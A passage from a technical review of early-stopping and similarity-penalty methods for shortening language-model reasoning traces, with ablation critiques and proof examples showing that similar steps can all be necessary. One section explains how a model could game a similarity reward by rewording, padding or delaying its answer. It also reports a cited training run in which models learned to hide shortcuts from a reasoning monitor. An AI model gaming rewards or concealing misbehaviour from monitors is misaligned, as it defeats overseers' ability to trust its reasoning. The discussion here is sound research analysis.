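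Tu and colleagues doubt that any fixed threshold can control overthinking, because the correct answer first appears at very different points across traces. This objection applies only partly to PUMA's similarity threshold, since a model that finishes early can also start repeating itself early, but it applies fully to the fallback, which uses the same 50-step minimum for easy and hard questions.

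### How much of the benefit comes from similarity

The researchers also ran PUMA with parts of it switched off. The results below are for the 7B model, with accuracy relative to full traces.

| Version | Accuracy change | Tokens saved | Trial answers per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PUMA | +2.2 | 35.6% | 14 |
| No fallback | +1.2 | 22.6% | 17 |
| No fallback or detector (trial answer at every step) | +0.3 | 37.3% | 55 |
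| No detector | −1.9 | 46.0% | 46 |
| No consistency check | −0.7 | 37.8% | 16 |
| No confidence check | −4.3 | 55.3% | 9 |
| Neither answer check | −14.0 | 66.1% | 5 |

Similarity is not a safe way to decide when to stop without the answer checks. Removing both checks lowered accuracy by 14 points on this model and by about 20 on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking.

The second and third rows best isolate the effect of similarity, because neither version has the fallback. Adding the detector raises accuracy by 0.9 points but lowers token savings by 14.7 points. For Qwen3, accuracy rises by 2.9 points and savings fall by 15.4. The detector therefore makes the system less quick to stop, and it cuts the number of trial answers by more than two-thirds.

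A simpler way to be cautious might help just as much, though, such as drawing trial answers at every fourth step or at random steps. Without the detector, PUMA compares trial answers from two consecutive steps. The detector usually puts several steps between them, and an answer that stays the same after more reasoning is better evidence for stopping, however the steps are chosen. The researchers did not test these alternatives in the running system, so the ablations don't show that similarity picks better stopping points than chance would.

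They came closest in a training experiment that fine-tuned the 7B model to stop on its own, using either PUMA's stopping points or points at fixed intervals. With reinforcement learning, the two versions averaged 67.0% and 63.2% respectively on three benchmarks, with similar savings. Nearly all of that difference again comes from three AIME questions. When the model instead learned by imitating shortened traces, PUMA's points did much better, 66.9% against 54.1%. But the fixed-interval traces ended at the first point where a forced answer happened to be correct, while PUMA's had also passed its confidence and consistency checks, and those checks could explain the gap.

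Two other results suggest that accuracy differences of about two points mean little here. The first is that Qwen3's accuracy fell by 2.0 points in the ablation table when the researchers removed the fallback, although according to the study's appendix they did not activate it for that model. Either the table or the appendix is wrong, or 2.0 points is the difference between two runs of the same system.

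Second, the 7B model's accuracy rose by 2.2 points at a similarity threshold of 0.35, didn't change at 0.30, and fell by 0.7 points at 0.40, where the savings also dropped by nearly half. A stricter threshold should produce fewer false flags and therefore safer stops, so a gain at only the middle setting looks more like luck.

The researchers also compared different detectors and lookback windows. These figures are averages over the 7B and Nemotron models:

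| Embedding model | Steps it compares with | Threshold | Accuracy change | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | Previous step | 0.35 | +1.3 | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuned | Previous 2 | 0.35 | −0.4 | 31.6% |
| Fine-tuned | Previous 4 | 0.35 | −2.5 | 34.2% |
| Fine-tuned | Previous 8 | 0.35 | −1.0 | 36.4% |
| Fine-tuned | All earlier steps | 0.35 | −2.9 | 41.9% |
| Not fine-tuned | Previous step | 0.42 | −3.1 | 41.7% |
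| Not fine-tuned | Previous step | 0.50 | −3.7 | 41.5% |

The study's text gives the loss from comparing each step with all earlier ones as 2.4 points, but the results for the two models average 2.9. The researchers attribute the loss to steps wrongly flagged as redundant, since a step can resemble a much earlier one and still move the argument forward. They also conclude that fine-tuning is essential.

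Both conclusions are plausible, but these tests are weak evidence for them. On the 7B model, comparing with all earlier steps saved 46.4% of the tokens, and using the untuned model saved 46.1% and 45.5%. Removing the detector altogether saved about as much (46.0%), probably because these versions flagged nearly every step. An untuned model often gives neighbouring steps a similarity far above 0.5, so a fair test would have tried thresholds such as 0.8 or 0.9. Setting every version to flag the same share of steps would have been better still.

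The choice of models makes the problem worse. Only these two models can end the trace on a single flag after step 50, so a detector that flags too much does more damage here than on the others.

The earlier comparison with two detectors that judge whether one step follows from another, without using embeddings, has a similar flaw. The detector that lost 3.8 points had only 10,000 training examples, a small fraction of what the embedding model had. More training might have closed the gap. The embedding model is clearly faster, though, at 21 milliseconds per question against about 93.

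### When the answer is known in advance

All these benchmarks score the final answer or, for code, the finished program. None scores a proof, so a system can stop before the argument is complete without being penalized.

In the PUMA evaluation, a language model, GPT-5.4-thinking, graded some of the shortened traces on a scale from 10 to 100. Compared with full traces, the average score rose from 15.7 to 40.2 for conciseness and from 41.5 to 57.5 for coherence. Completeness, which measures whether the trace contains a sufficient derivation of the answer, fell from 67.6 to 64.8. The drop is small, but completeness is the score most likely to show that PUMA cut something necessary. The overall grade also rose, but this is less informative because the grader was instructed not to reward repeated checks or extra exploration.

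Proof questions would be a much harder test for PUMA. Suppose the task is to show that $n^3-n$ is divisible by 6 for every whole number $n$. The question already states the conclusion, so the model can give the same trial answer with high confidence at every step. Both answer checks then pass automatically, so the decision to stop depends on the detector alone.

Two flags are enough to make PUMA stop. At the published error rate, a proof of 50 necessary steps has about an 84% chance of getting at least two false flags, if the errors are independent, so PUMA would usually end a long proof before it was finished. This is a calculation, not an experiment, and the true error rate on proofs could be higher or lower. But it shows how much PUMA relies on having an answer to check.

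### Following the model's internal states

Other methods use vectors from inside the reasoning model, so they don't need a separate embedding model. *CoRE* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2025) represents each step by the model's hidden state at the step's last token, which is the vector the model uses to predict the next token. Its stopping method, CoRE-Eval, looks for a repeating pattern in how much this state changes from step to step, rather than for a step that resembles an earlier one.

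If $h_t$ is the hidden state at the end of step $t$, the size of the change is

$$z_t=\lVert h_{t+1}-h_t\rVert\,\bigl(1-\cos(h_t,h_{t+1})\bigr)$$

The value is large when the state moves far and also changes direction. CoRE-Eval keeps the last 32 positions in view and compares the recent values of $z$ with those $\ell$ steps earlier, for every $\ell$ from 1 to 8:

$$r_t^{(\ell)}=\text{correlation between }(z_{t-1},\dots,z_{t-32+\ell})\text{ and }(z_{t-1-\ell},\dots,z_{t-32})$$

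The $\ell$ with the highest correlation is the most likely loop length. If that correlation is at least 0.7 and the loop length stays stable for eight steps in a row, CoRE-Eval ends the reasoning and prompts the model for the answer.

In one of the published examples, the model has to evaluate $(1+2i)6-3i$. The 6 is only a factor, but the model repeatedly proposes a binomial expansion to compute the sixth power of $1+2i$, expresses doubt and starts again. The values of $z$ are 87.4, 51.0, 48.7 and 46.2 in one round of four steps, and 88.1, 51.3, 48.3 and 46.1 in the next.

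The two rounds are almost the same, so a shift of four steps gives a correlation above 0.99. A shift of two gives about −0.32. Without intervention, the model continued to its limit of 8,192 tokens and never answered. CoRE-Eval stopped the model after 4,429 tokens, and it gave the correct answer, $6+9i$.

This approach can find loops that a comparison of neighbouring steps would miss, since the steps within one round of a loop may differ a lot. But $z$ measures only how much the state changes, not what the steps contain. A model that works through many cases in the same way (substitute, simplify, conclude) could produce a regular pattern in $z$ even though every case is new.

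The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, followed by the share of tokens saved.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | +1.3, 28% | +3.3, 33% | 0.0, 14% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | −1.5, 30% | +0.8, 21% | +3.3, 15% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | +0.6, 21% | +3.5, 36% | +10.0, 25% |

The average gain in accuracy is 2.4 points. Li and colleagues report 3.58 in their text and "around 10%" in their summary. The 10% figure fits only the largest model's result on AIME, a net gain of three questions out of 30.

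A model that loops until it runs out of tokens gets no credit, so the gains from stopping it and giving it a chance to answer are real. But CoRE-Eval's setup probably produced more loops than usual, because the model always chose the most likely next token, which tends to encourage repetition. The PUMA experiments instead used the random sampling that the models' developers recommend. CoRE-Eval's savings may therefore be smaller in normal use.

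Another of the published successes also shows that a correct final answer doesn't always come from sound reasoning. The AIME question asks for the inradius of a triangle as a fraction $m/n$ in lowest terms, and then for $m+n$. The model had just derived the contradiction 544 = 4048 when CoRE-Eval stopped its reasoning. It then wrote that 272/2024 equals 192/5 and answered 192 + 5 = 197. The two fractions are about 0.13 and 38.4, but 197 is correct, so the benchmark counts the problem as solved. The model may have remembered the answer.

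Liu and Wang also use hidden states, but as input to a small trained network. For each training trace, they find the first sentence after which the trial answer no longer changes, and they train the network to recognise that point. The training labels come from the model's own answers, so the method doesn't need correct ones. This method did far better than their simple rule of waiting for repeated answers. On MATH-500, it cut R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's token use by 28%, while accuracy fell from 91% to 89%. It cut QwQ-32B's token use by 32%, but accuracy fell from 98% to 93%. They report no results for this method on the AIME, where the simple rule failed worst.

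A third internal signal is how close the model is to ending its reasoning on its own. *The Evolution of Thought* (Wei et al., 2026), as described in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, divides a trace into a phase of active reasoning and a later, largely redundant phase. The boundary between them is the reasoning completion point. One way to look for it is to track how highly the model ranks the end-of-thinking marker among the possible next tokens.

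Liu and Wang found that this marker is often among the ten likeliest tokens after a sentence, but the model tends to produce words such as "wait" or "but" instead. They tried raising the marker's score, with a larger increase when the model strongly favoured a few tokens. On MATH-500, this cut the 7B model's accuracy from 91% to 65% and saved 30% of its tokens, while QwQ-32B lost 2 points of accuracy and wrote slightly more. A high rank for the marker is therefore not enough to show that the reasoning is complete, at least when a system acts on it without checking the answer.

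## Penalising similarity during training

A program that stops a model early leaves the model unchanged and has to monitor every trace. Developers can instead train the model to write less. The PUMA researchers tried this too, but they used similarity only to help choose where to cut the training traces. *Reconsidering Overthinking* (Zhen, Hong and colleagues, 2025) builds similarity into the reward for reinforcement learning. A correct response gets a lower reward if neighbouring passages of its reasoning are similar, and the reward is also reduced if the response continues after the answer.

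### How the reward works

The method looks for the first sentence that states the correct answer in the form expected of a final answer. The text up to the end of that sentence is the first correct solution, and the rest is post-answer redundancy, which Zhen and colleagues call external. If $T_{\text{fcs}}$ is the number of tokens in the first correct solution and $T_{\text{total}}$ the number in the whole response, the external redundancy degree is

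$$\text{ERD}=1-\frac{T_{\text{fcs}}}{T_{\text{total}}}$$

To measure internal redundancy, a program groups the $N$ sentences of the first correct solution into overlapping windows. Each window contains a tenth of the sentences, and each starts a twentieth of the way further on than the last, with both numbers rounded down. A solution of 100 sentences gives 19 windows of ten sentences. If the $M$ windows have embeddings $w_1,\dots,w_M$, the internal redundancy degree is the average similarity of neighbours:

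$$\text{IRD}=\frac{\cos(w_1,w_2)+\cos(w_2,w_3)+\dots+\cos(w_{M-1},w_M)}{M-1}$$

A wrong answer earns nothing. For a correct one, the accuracy reward $R_{\text{acc}}$ shrinks by two multipliers:

$$R=R_{\text{acc}}\cdot p_{\text{int}}\cdot p_{\text{ext}},\qquad p_{\text{int}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{20(\text{IRD}-0.7)}},\qquad p_{\text{ext}}=1-\text{ERD}$$

The curve for $p_{\text{int}}$ has a slope parameter of 20 and is centred on a similarity of 0.7 (a dissimilarity of 0.3). The multiplier is about 0.98 at an internal redundancy of 0.5, 0.88 at 0.6, 0.50 at 0.7 and 0.12 at 0.8. Zhen and colleagues chose this shape because consecutive steps need some common content to be coherent, and a linear penalty would keep pushing the similarity down.

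Suppose a correct response has 1,000 tokens, reaches the answer after 600 and has an internal redundancy of 0.6. It earns $0.88\times0.6=0.53$ of the full reward. Without the last 400 tokens, it would earn 0.88. If it kept those tokens and its internal redundancy were 0.8, it would earn only 0.07.

Training can discourage a correct response even though wrong ones get no reward. If a GRPO group consists of four correct responses with no tail and internal redundancies of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, their advantages are about 1.06, 0.76, −0.35 and −1.47. The update makes the last two less likely, as if they were wrong.

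The penalty may have no effect on hard questions. If only one of 16 responses is correct, GRPO gives it an advantage of 3.87 regardless of its multiplier, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the multiplier.

### Why the score starts near 0.5

Neighbouring windows share about half their sentences, which raises their similarity by construction. Suppose, as before, that a window's vector is the average of its sentence vectors and that any two different sentences are equally similar. If two windows with no sentence in common have similarity $s$, two that share half their sentences have

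$$\frac{1+s}{2}$$

Even completely unrelated sentences would then score 0.5. The penalty is centred at 0.7, which corresponds to a similarity of only 0.4 between separate passages. Passages in a mathematical argument could easily be that similar because they share a subject and symbols. Real embedding models don't simply average, so these numbers are only a guide.

The overlap helps explain why human-written solutions also score well above zero. Zhen and colleagues compared R1's traces with human solutions and GPT-4o's output on 20 questions each from AIME 2024, GPQA and LiveCodeBench. R1's traces had the highest average similarity on all three benchmarks. This result is reasonable evidence that the score reflects wordiness, though reference solutions also differ from traces in other ways, such as leaving out failed attempts. It doesn't show that any particular pair of similar windows contains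 a repetition.

Zhen and colleagues therefore treat the score as a relative measure and don't aim to reduce it to zero. They note that very low similarity can indicate an abrupt jump in the reasoning, and that some subjects may need high similarity for formal precision. They also acknowledge that the score can miss repetition when a model rewords the same reasoning.

### Most of the savings come from after the answer

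Zhen and colleagues trained two R1-Distill-Qwen models with both penalties. Each cell gives the value before and after training.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Tokens | Internal redundancy | Share of text after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 84.1% → 84.9% | 1,555 → 513 | 0.74 → 0.50 | 43% → 6% |
| 1.5B, MATH500 | 82.2% → 83.8% | 3,549 → 1,505 | 0.78 → 0.51 | 55% → 8% |
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 28.5% → 34.0% | 8,681 → 6,077 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 29% → 11% |
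| 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% → 90.9% | 844 → 318 | 0.70 → 0.52 | 36% → 7% |
| 7B, MATH500 | 91.2% → 89.8% | 2,836 → 1,200 | 0.78 → 0.59 | 52% → 6% |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 52.3% → 53.2% | 7,241 → 5,025 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 31% → 4% |

Average response length fell by 41.3% for the smaller model and 40.1% for the larger one, with little loss of accuracy. The long AIME responses dominate these averages. On GSM8K, the models wrote over 60% less.

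On the AIME, internal redundancy hardly changed, so lower similarity cannot explain the drop in tokens. Multiplying the token counts by the shares of text before and after the answer gives a rough estimate of where the drop occurred. For the 7B model on the AIME, the text after the answer shrank from about 2,250 tokens to 190, while the text before it shrank only from 4,990 to 4,840. On MATH500, most of the drop also came after the answer. GSM8K, the easiest benchmark, was the only one where the reasoning before the answer shrank by nearly half.

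One possible reason is the GRPO effect described above, since the model would learn little about rarely solved questions from a penalty that hardly affects them. The training problems may also have been easier than those in the AIME.

Zhen and colleagues also compared their method with Laser-DE, which rewards shorter responses without measuring similarity. For the 1.5B model, the two methods had the same average accuracy, but Laser-DE reduced token use by only 24%. For the 7B model, Laser-DE reduced token use by 35% and its average accuracy was 1.4 points higher. Laser-DE left internal redundancy roughly unchanged, so shortening a model's responses doesn't necessarily make neighbouring passages less alike.

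Zhen and colleagues say their method best balances accuracy and length overall. Their scores match accuracy divided by the square root of the token count. Under this formula, a model that halves its tokens can lose 29% of its accuracy without scoring worse. By this measure, their method came first on MATH500 and the AIME for both models, but not on GSM8K.

They also tested the penalties separately, with responses limited to 6,000 tokens during training. Either penalty alone reduced the average length to about 3,100 tokens, and both together reduced it to about 2,600, so adding the second shortened responses much less than the first did. Each penalty had little effect on the score that the other targets, so the two do different things.

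### What lower similarity costs

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's accuracy and so hide any damage from the penalties. To avoid this, Zhen and colleagues ran a further experiment on DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a version of the 1.5B model that other researchers had already trained until its accuracy levelled off. They first applied only the post-answer penalty. Once the share of text after the answer settled at 9%, they replaced that penalty with the internal one and tested the model as its internal redundancy fell.

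| Stage | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Tokens on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 87.8% | 87.7% | 41.1% | 7,561 |
| Post-answer text reduced to 9% | 87.2% | 87.6% | 41.0% | 6,681 |
| Internal redundancy 0.76 | 87.2% | 86.7% | 38.4% | 6,555 |
| Internal redundancy 0.68 | 86.5% | 84.0% | 38.2% | 5,504 |
| Internal redundancy 0.60 | 85.4% | 83.5% | 34.7% | 4,810 |

Removing most of the post-answer text had almost no effect on accuracy, which dipped by about two points early in that stage and then recovered. The penalty does not apply to a check that corrects a wrong answer, because the first correct answer comes after that check. But a model cannot reliably distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, so training it not to recheck the right ones could also stop it from rechecking the wrong ones. If this happened, it did not noticeably lower accuracy on these benchmarks.

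Reducing internal redundancy to 0.60 lowered scores by another 6.3 points on the AIME and 4.1 on MATH500. Zhen and colleagues suggest that the model learned to leave out intermediate steps, which makes neighbouring passages less similar but forces the model to make larger jumps than it can manage. The falling token counts fit this explanation, but they don't show whether the missing text consisted of necessary steps.

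The experiment also has a confound. For the second stage, Zhen and colleagues cut the maximum response length from 16,000 to 8,000 tokens to keep the model from drifting towards longer responses. AIME responses averaged 6,681 tokens at that point, so some were probably longer than the new limit. A response that runs out of tokens before answering earns no reward, so the lower limit alone would discourage long reasoning. A run with the lower limit but no similarity penalty would separate the two effects, but the published comparison doesn't include one.

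The token limit is unlikely to explain all of the lost accuracy. Responses on GSM8K and MATH500 averaged under 2,000 tokens at the start of the second stage, far below the limit, and accuracy still fell on both. Zhen and colleagues found similar trends with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The similarity penalty, or the shortening it causes, therefore probably lowers accuracy somewhat, but how much it contributed to the AIME loss is unknown.

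This experiment also makes the main results look less favourable. DeepScaleR ended at 85.4%, 83.5% and 34.7% on the three benchmarks, almost the same as the 1.5B model in the main experiment, which ended at 84.9%, 83.8% and 34.0%. The main experiment's AIME score counts as a gain because the model started at 28.5%, but DeepScaleR started at 41.1%, so a model of this size and origin can do considerably better. The amount of training differed, so the penalty may not be what held back the model in the main experiment, but its stable accuracy is not good evidence that the penalty is harmless.

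### How a model could satisfy the penalty without reasoning better

The reward depends on features of the text that usually accompany redundancy, and a model can change those features without removing the redundancy, most simply by varying the wording. The penalty could therefore favour a trace like R1's for 2 plus 3, which redoes the sum with different objects, over one that repeats the sum in the same words.

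The model could also raise the multiplier by padding its solution, because the internal score is an average. If all the neighbouring windows in a solution have a similarity of 0.8, the multiplier is 0.12. If the model then adds an equal amount of varied but pointless text with a similarity of 0.5, the average falls to about 0.65 and the multiplier rises to 0.73, although every repetition is still there.

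A model can also avoid the post-answer penalty without shortening its output, by stating its answer later. Suppose it takes 400 tokens to derive an answer and 400 to check it. Then $p_{\text{ext}}$ is 0.5 if the model states the answer before the check, and 1 if it waits until after.

Zhen and colleagues' results show no sign of large-scale padding or delayed answers, since responses got shorter and the text before the answer did not grow. Rewording is harder to rule out, because that would require counting repeated derivations before and after training with a method that doesn't rely on similarity.

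Google has published a clear example of a penalty that changed what a model wrote more than what it did. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts, meaning ways of getting a high score without properly doing the task, accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. The penalty was unrelated to similarity.

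Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small run that did not contribute to any production model, in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

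In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant. This suggests that the pressure on the text caused the decline, though the comparison covers only two runs.

A similarity penalty is probably less dangerous, because it gives the model no direct reason to conceal misbehaviour. Training pressure on a trace doesn't have to make it unreadable, and Google DeepMind's alignment team has developed a framework for working out when such training is safe, according to *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*. But the model could, in the same way, learn to make repetition harder to detect instead of repeating itself less.

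### Other rewards that use repetition or similarity

Some researchers penalise similarity to stop models from exploiting another reward. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) train small models to answer questions about a supplied text. A separate model gives each sentence of the trace +1 if the text supports it and −1 otherwise. A model could exploit this by repeating supported sentences, so Nie and colleagues match each sentence with the most similar earlier one and penalise repeated matches above a threshold. Their full method improved accuracy by 7.29% and faithfulness to the text by 1.73% over the best alternative, but these figures don't isolate the effect of the similarity penalty.

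*NPG-Muse* (2025) trains models on hard graph problems, combining a penalty for specific patterns of repetition with rewards for good solutions and correct formatting. It warns that length is an unreliable sign of overthinking and that reducing length may prevent deeper reasoning.

*Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) scores redundancy without measuring similarity. The score is the share of steps labelled as reviews plus the response's length divided by the average length for that question. A response of average length in which three of ten steps are reviews scores 1.3. Training then favours lower-scoring responses among those with correct answers. This avoids mistaking similar calculations for repeats, but it penalises a review that caught an error as much as one that found nothing.

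Similarity can also earn a reward if the comparison is with a reference solution instead of the model's own earlier steps. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) uses this to give partial credit to agents, models that carry out tasks over many actions, when an attempt fails. A scoring model reads each failed step together with each reference step and rates their similarity from 0 to 1. If the similarity $M$ to a reference step exceeds a threshold, the failed step can earn

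$$\frac{\max(0,\,M-\lambda)}{1-\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the level at which credit starts. With $\lambda=0.5$, a similarity of 0.9 earns 0.8. The paper doesn't reward raw similarity because agents often repeat actions and observations without getting any further. A step earns credit only if it matches a reference step beyond all those already credited, so repeating a step earns nothing extra.

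This rule can also credit similar steps that are all necessary. If the reference tests n = 3 and then n = 4, an attempt that does the same can earn credit for both. But the scoring model has to distinguish the two tests. If it matches the attempt's test of n = 3 to the reference step for n = 4, the attempt's test of n = 4 can no longer earn credit for that step.

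## Derivations in which similar steps are all necessary

Stopping rules and training penalties based on similarity rest on the assumption that a step very close to an earlier one adds little. This assumption is false for many proofs, which have to repeat nearly the same argument several times with one condition changed. Sometimes every version succeeds and the proof needs them all, and sometimes one fails, which shows that the claim is false.

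### A false claim that survives two cases out of three

Consider the claim that 3 divides $n^2-1$ for every integer $n$. Dividing an integer by 3 leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 2, so every integer has the form $3k$, $3k+1$ or $3k+2$. Suppose a model checks the cases in this order:

| Case | Calculation | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| $n=3k+1$ | $n^2-1=9k^2+6k=3(3k^2+2k)$ | So 3 divides $n^2-1$ |
| $n=3k+2$ | $n^2-1=9k^2+12k+3=3(3k^2+4k+1)$ | So 3 divides $n^2-1$ |
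| $n=3k$ | $n^2-1=9k^2-1=3(3k^2)-1$ | So 3 does not divide $n^2-1$ |

The claim is false, since for $n=3$, $n^2-1$ is 8, which is not divisible by 3. The case $n=3k$ refutes the claim, but it has the same layout as the other two cases, with a few different symbols and one extra "not". If a filter deletes it as a repetition, the two remaining calculations are correct, but neither refutes the claim. Spot checks may not reveal the problem, because the claim holds for two-thirds of all integers, including 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8.

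An early-exit system can do the same damage if it flags $n=3k+2$ as a repeat of $n=3k+1$ and ends the trace before the model writes $n=3k$, the case that fails. Starting with $n=3k$ would avoid this, but there is usually no way to tell in advance which case will fail. A current model would probably find this counterexample at once, but with a harder claim it may find the exception only by working through the cases.

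Which cases are necessary depends on what the model is trying to establish:

| Task | Cases it needs |
|---|---|
| Refute "3 divides $n^2-1$ for every $n$" | $3k$ |
| Prove "3 divides $n^2-1$ whenever 3 does not divide $n$" | $3k+1$ and $3k+2$ |
| Prove "3 divides $n^2-1$ exactly when 3 does not divide $n$" | All three |

The text of the three steps could be identical in all three tasks. A detector that uses only this text would then give the same scores and flags each time, so it would be wrong in at least one task.

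Whether a step is necessary also depends on the proof. We can prove the second statement in the table without splitting it into cases. One of the consecutive integers $n-1$, $n$ and $n+1$ is always divisible by 3, so if $n$ is not, then $(n-1)(n+1)=n^2-1$ must be. But a filter that removes a case from the longer proof does not produce this shorter one.

### Other arguments that repeat themselves

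The same thing happens in other common forms of argument. In each of these examples, the later step resembles the earlier one and reveals an error.

| Pattern | Earlier step | Similar later step | What the later step reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both directions of an equivalence | If $x=3$, then $x^2=9$ | If $x^2=9$, is $x=3$? | Not necessarily, since $x$ could be −3 |
| Each axiom of a definition | "Differs by at most 1" is symmetric | Is "differs by at most 1" transitive? | No: 1 is close to 2 and 2 to 3, but 1 is not close to 3 |
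| Base case and induction step | If $k^2+k$ is odd, so is $(k+1)^2+(k+1)$ | Is $1^2+1$ odd? | No, it is 2 |
| One estimate for several terms | $0.5^2\le 0.5$ | Is $1.5^2\le 1.5$? | No, $1.5^2$ is 2.25 |
| Chain of equalities | $a^2-b^2=ab-b^2$ | $(a-b)(a+b)=b(a-b)$ | The next line divides by $a-b$, which may be zero |
| Recheck | $17\times24=398$ | $17\times24=408$ | The first product was wrong |

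In the induction example, a short step is essential. Induction proves a statement for every positive integer by showing that it holds for 1 and that if it holds for an integer $k$, it also holds for $k+1$. The second part is valid for the claim that $n^2+n$ is odd, because the value for $k+1$ exceeds the value for $k$ by $2(k+1)$, and adding an even number to an odd one gives an odd number. But $n^2+n$ is even for every $n$, so the claim is never true, and only checking the base case shows this.

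The inequality $t^2\le t$ holds for numbers between 0 and 1. A model might use it three times to argue that $a^2+b^2+c^2\le a+b+c$. If the numbers are 0.2, 0.5 and 1.5, the left side is 2.54 and the right side is 2.2. The first two applications are valid, but the third fails because 1.5 is greater than 1.

The chain of equalities comes from a well-known false proof that 2 equals 1. It starts with $a=b$, reaches the factored line in the table, cancels $a-b$ to get $a+b=b$, and concludes that $2b=b$. Without the factored line, the proof goes straight from $a^2-b^2=ab-b^2$ to $a+b=b$, and a reader can easily miss the division by zero. Removing a line from a correct chain does less harm, because a reader can often restore it.

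When a similar step succeeds, removing it leaves part of the conclusion unproved, though it doesn't make the conclusion false. For example, proving one direction doesn't establish an equivalence, and a proof that a relation is an equivalence relation must show that it is reflexive, symmetric and transitive.

Rechecks are the most awkward pattern to label. *ATTNPO* (2026), a method for training models to reason more briefly, uses instructions that usually count a verification as redundant if the reasoning before it was correct. An annotator with the finished solution can usually tell whether it was, but a similarity score doesn't contain that information. For example, a line that confirms 408 and a line that corrects 398 to 408 may look almost the same.

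### Identical words under different assumptions

Two steps can match word for word and still both be necessary. In the divisibility example, the calculations for $n=3k+1$ and $n=3k+2$ both end with "So 3 divides $n^2-1$". If a program splits the trace into sentences, these two have identical embeddings and a similarity of 1, even though they are about different integers.

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) describes a proof checker in which a language model records the local context of each step, meaning the definitions, assumptions and earlier results that the step may use. Assumptions made inside a case expire when the case ends. A step is valid if its assertion follows from this context, together with established outside results and routine rules of inference. Under this definition, identical sentences in different cases are different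 steps. An embedding model that receives only the sentence cannot distinguish them, however it is trained, because its input leaves out the context.

The same ambiguity affects long searches. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) studies models that get stuck in loops, and its examples from Qwen3-8B's loops include "Therefore, this assignment is invalid" and "No valid pairs". A model that correctly rules out 20 different assignments one by one also writes such sentences. To distinguish this search from a loop, a detector has to identify which assignment each sentence refers to.

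Mathematicians do have an accepted way to leave out a similar case, which is to write "without loss of generality". *Mathematical foundations for symmetric programming and reasoning* (2026) cites an exact version from the standard library of Agda, a language for computer-checked proofs:

$$\big(\forall a,b:\ a\,R\,b\Rightarrow Q(a,b)\big)\ \Rightarrow\ \forall a,b:\ Q(a,b)$$

The rule requires that the relation $R$ hold between any two elements in at least one direction, as $\le$ does for numbers, and that the property $Q$ be symmetric, meaning that $Q(a,b)$ implies $Q(b,a)$. The statement "the larger of $a$ and $b$ plus the smaller equals $a+b$" is symmetric, so proving it for $a\le b$ is enough. The statement "$b-a=|b-a|$" is also true whenever $a\le b$, but it isn't symmetric, and it fails for $a=2$ and $b=1$.

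Skipping a case is justified by a property of the claim, such as symmetry, that someone has to establish. The "without loss of generality" commands in the proof assistants Rocq, Isabelle and Lean add a statement that the user must prove. Close similarity between the texts of two cases may suggest a symmetry but does not prove it.

### Necessary for the answer, necessary for the proof

Most of the redundancy measures described earlier test whether the model can still give the right answer after losing part of its trace. A proof has to meet a different standard. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) point out in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* that mathematicians accept a claim because a sound argument establishes it, not because it seems likely or holds in some instances. They also note that models sometimes reach right answers through invalid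 inferences.

The two standards can differ greatly, as in R1's trace on the seating problem, where one step out of 141 was enough for the answer. Zhai and colleagues count the other 140 steps as redundant and describe them as a lengthy double count, another attempt with different events, a check on the smaller case $n=5$, and several more rounds of checking. Much of this is surely repetition, but it also contains nearly all the written work that could justify the answer. Stopping the trace after one step would keep the answer but remove nearly everything a reader would need for a proof.

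The test that deletes one step at a time has the same limitation. In a proof that covers three cases, it would probably label every case unnecessary, although removing any one of them would leave the proof incomplete.

In ordinary mathematics problems, reasoning that reaches the correct answer can also vary sharply in quality. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) scored the reasoning in 996 traces that had reached the correct answer, out of 2,100 in total, and the scores formed two separate peaks.

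One defence of shortening is that a trace is usually scratch work, not the proof the user receives, so a model that stops early may still write out every case in its final response. This works well if the missing steps are routine, but if one of them fails and the model has not yet discovered this, it may write a confident proof of a false statement.

### What proof graders accept

Grading instructions show how much a written proof may leave out. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models find mistakes in proofs. It uses 200 AI-written solutions to 80 recent competition problems, most of which asked for more than a final answer. Fifty-two annotators labeled the solutions' 1,860 steps as correct or incorrect.

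The annotators' instructions include the example "Case 2 follows by a similar argument to Case 1". Annotators can mark such a step correct only after verifying that the assumptions behind the first result hold in the new case and that the earlier reasoning applies there. If the proof leaves out a case entirely, they mark its conclusion incorrect. If the missing case is part of the derivation of an intermediate result, they also mark as incorrect both that result and every later step that depends on it.

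In a proof that 3 divides $n^2-1$ whenever 3 does not divide $n$, the sentence "the case $n=3k+2$ is similar" would therefore pass. In a proof of the false claim, "the case $n=3k$ is similar" would fail, because the annotator would try the calculation and it wouldn't work. Deleting the case fails in both proofs. A short reference to a similar argument is much safer than deletion because the reader still knows what to check, and it saves most of the text.

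Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, give similar rules to language models that grade olympiad-level proofs. An AI coding agent developed the grading prompts by testing them on proofs that human experts had scored. Between them, the prompts reject:

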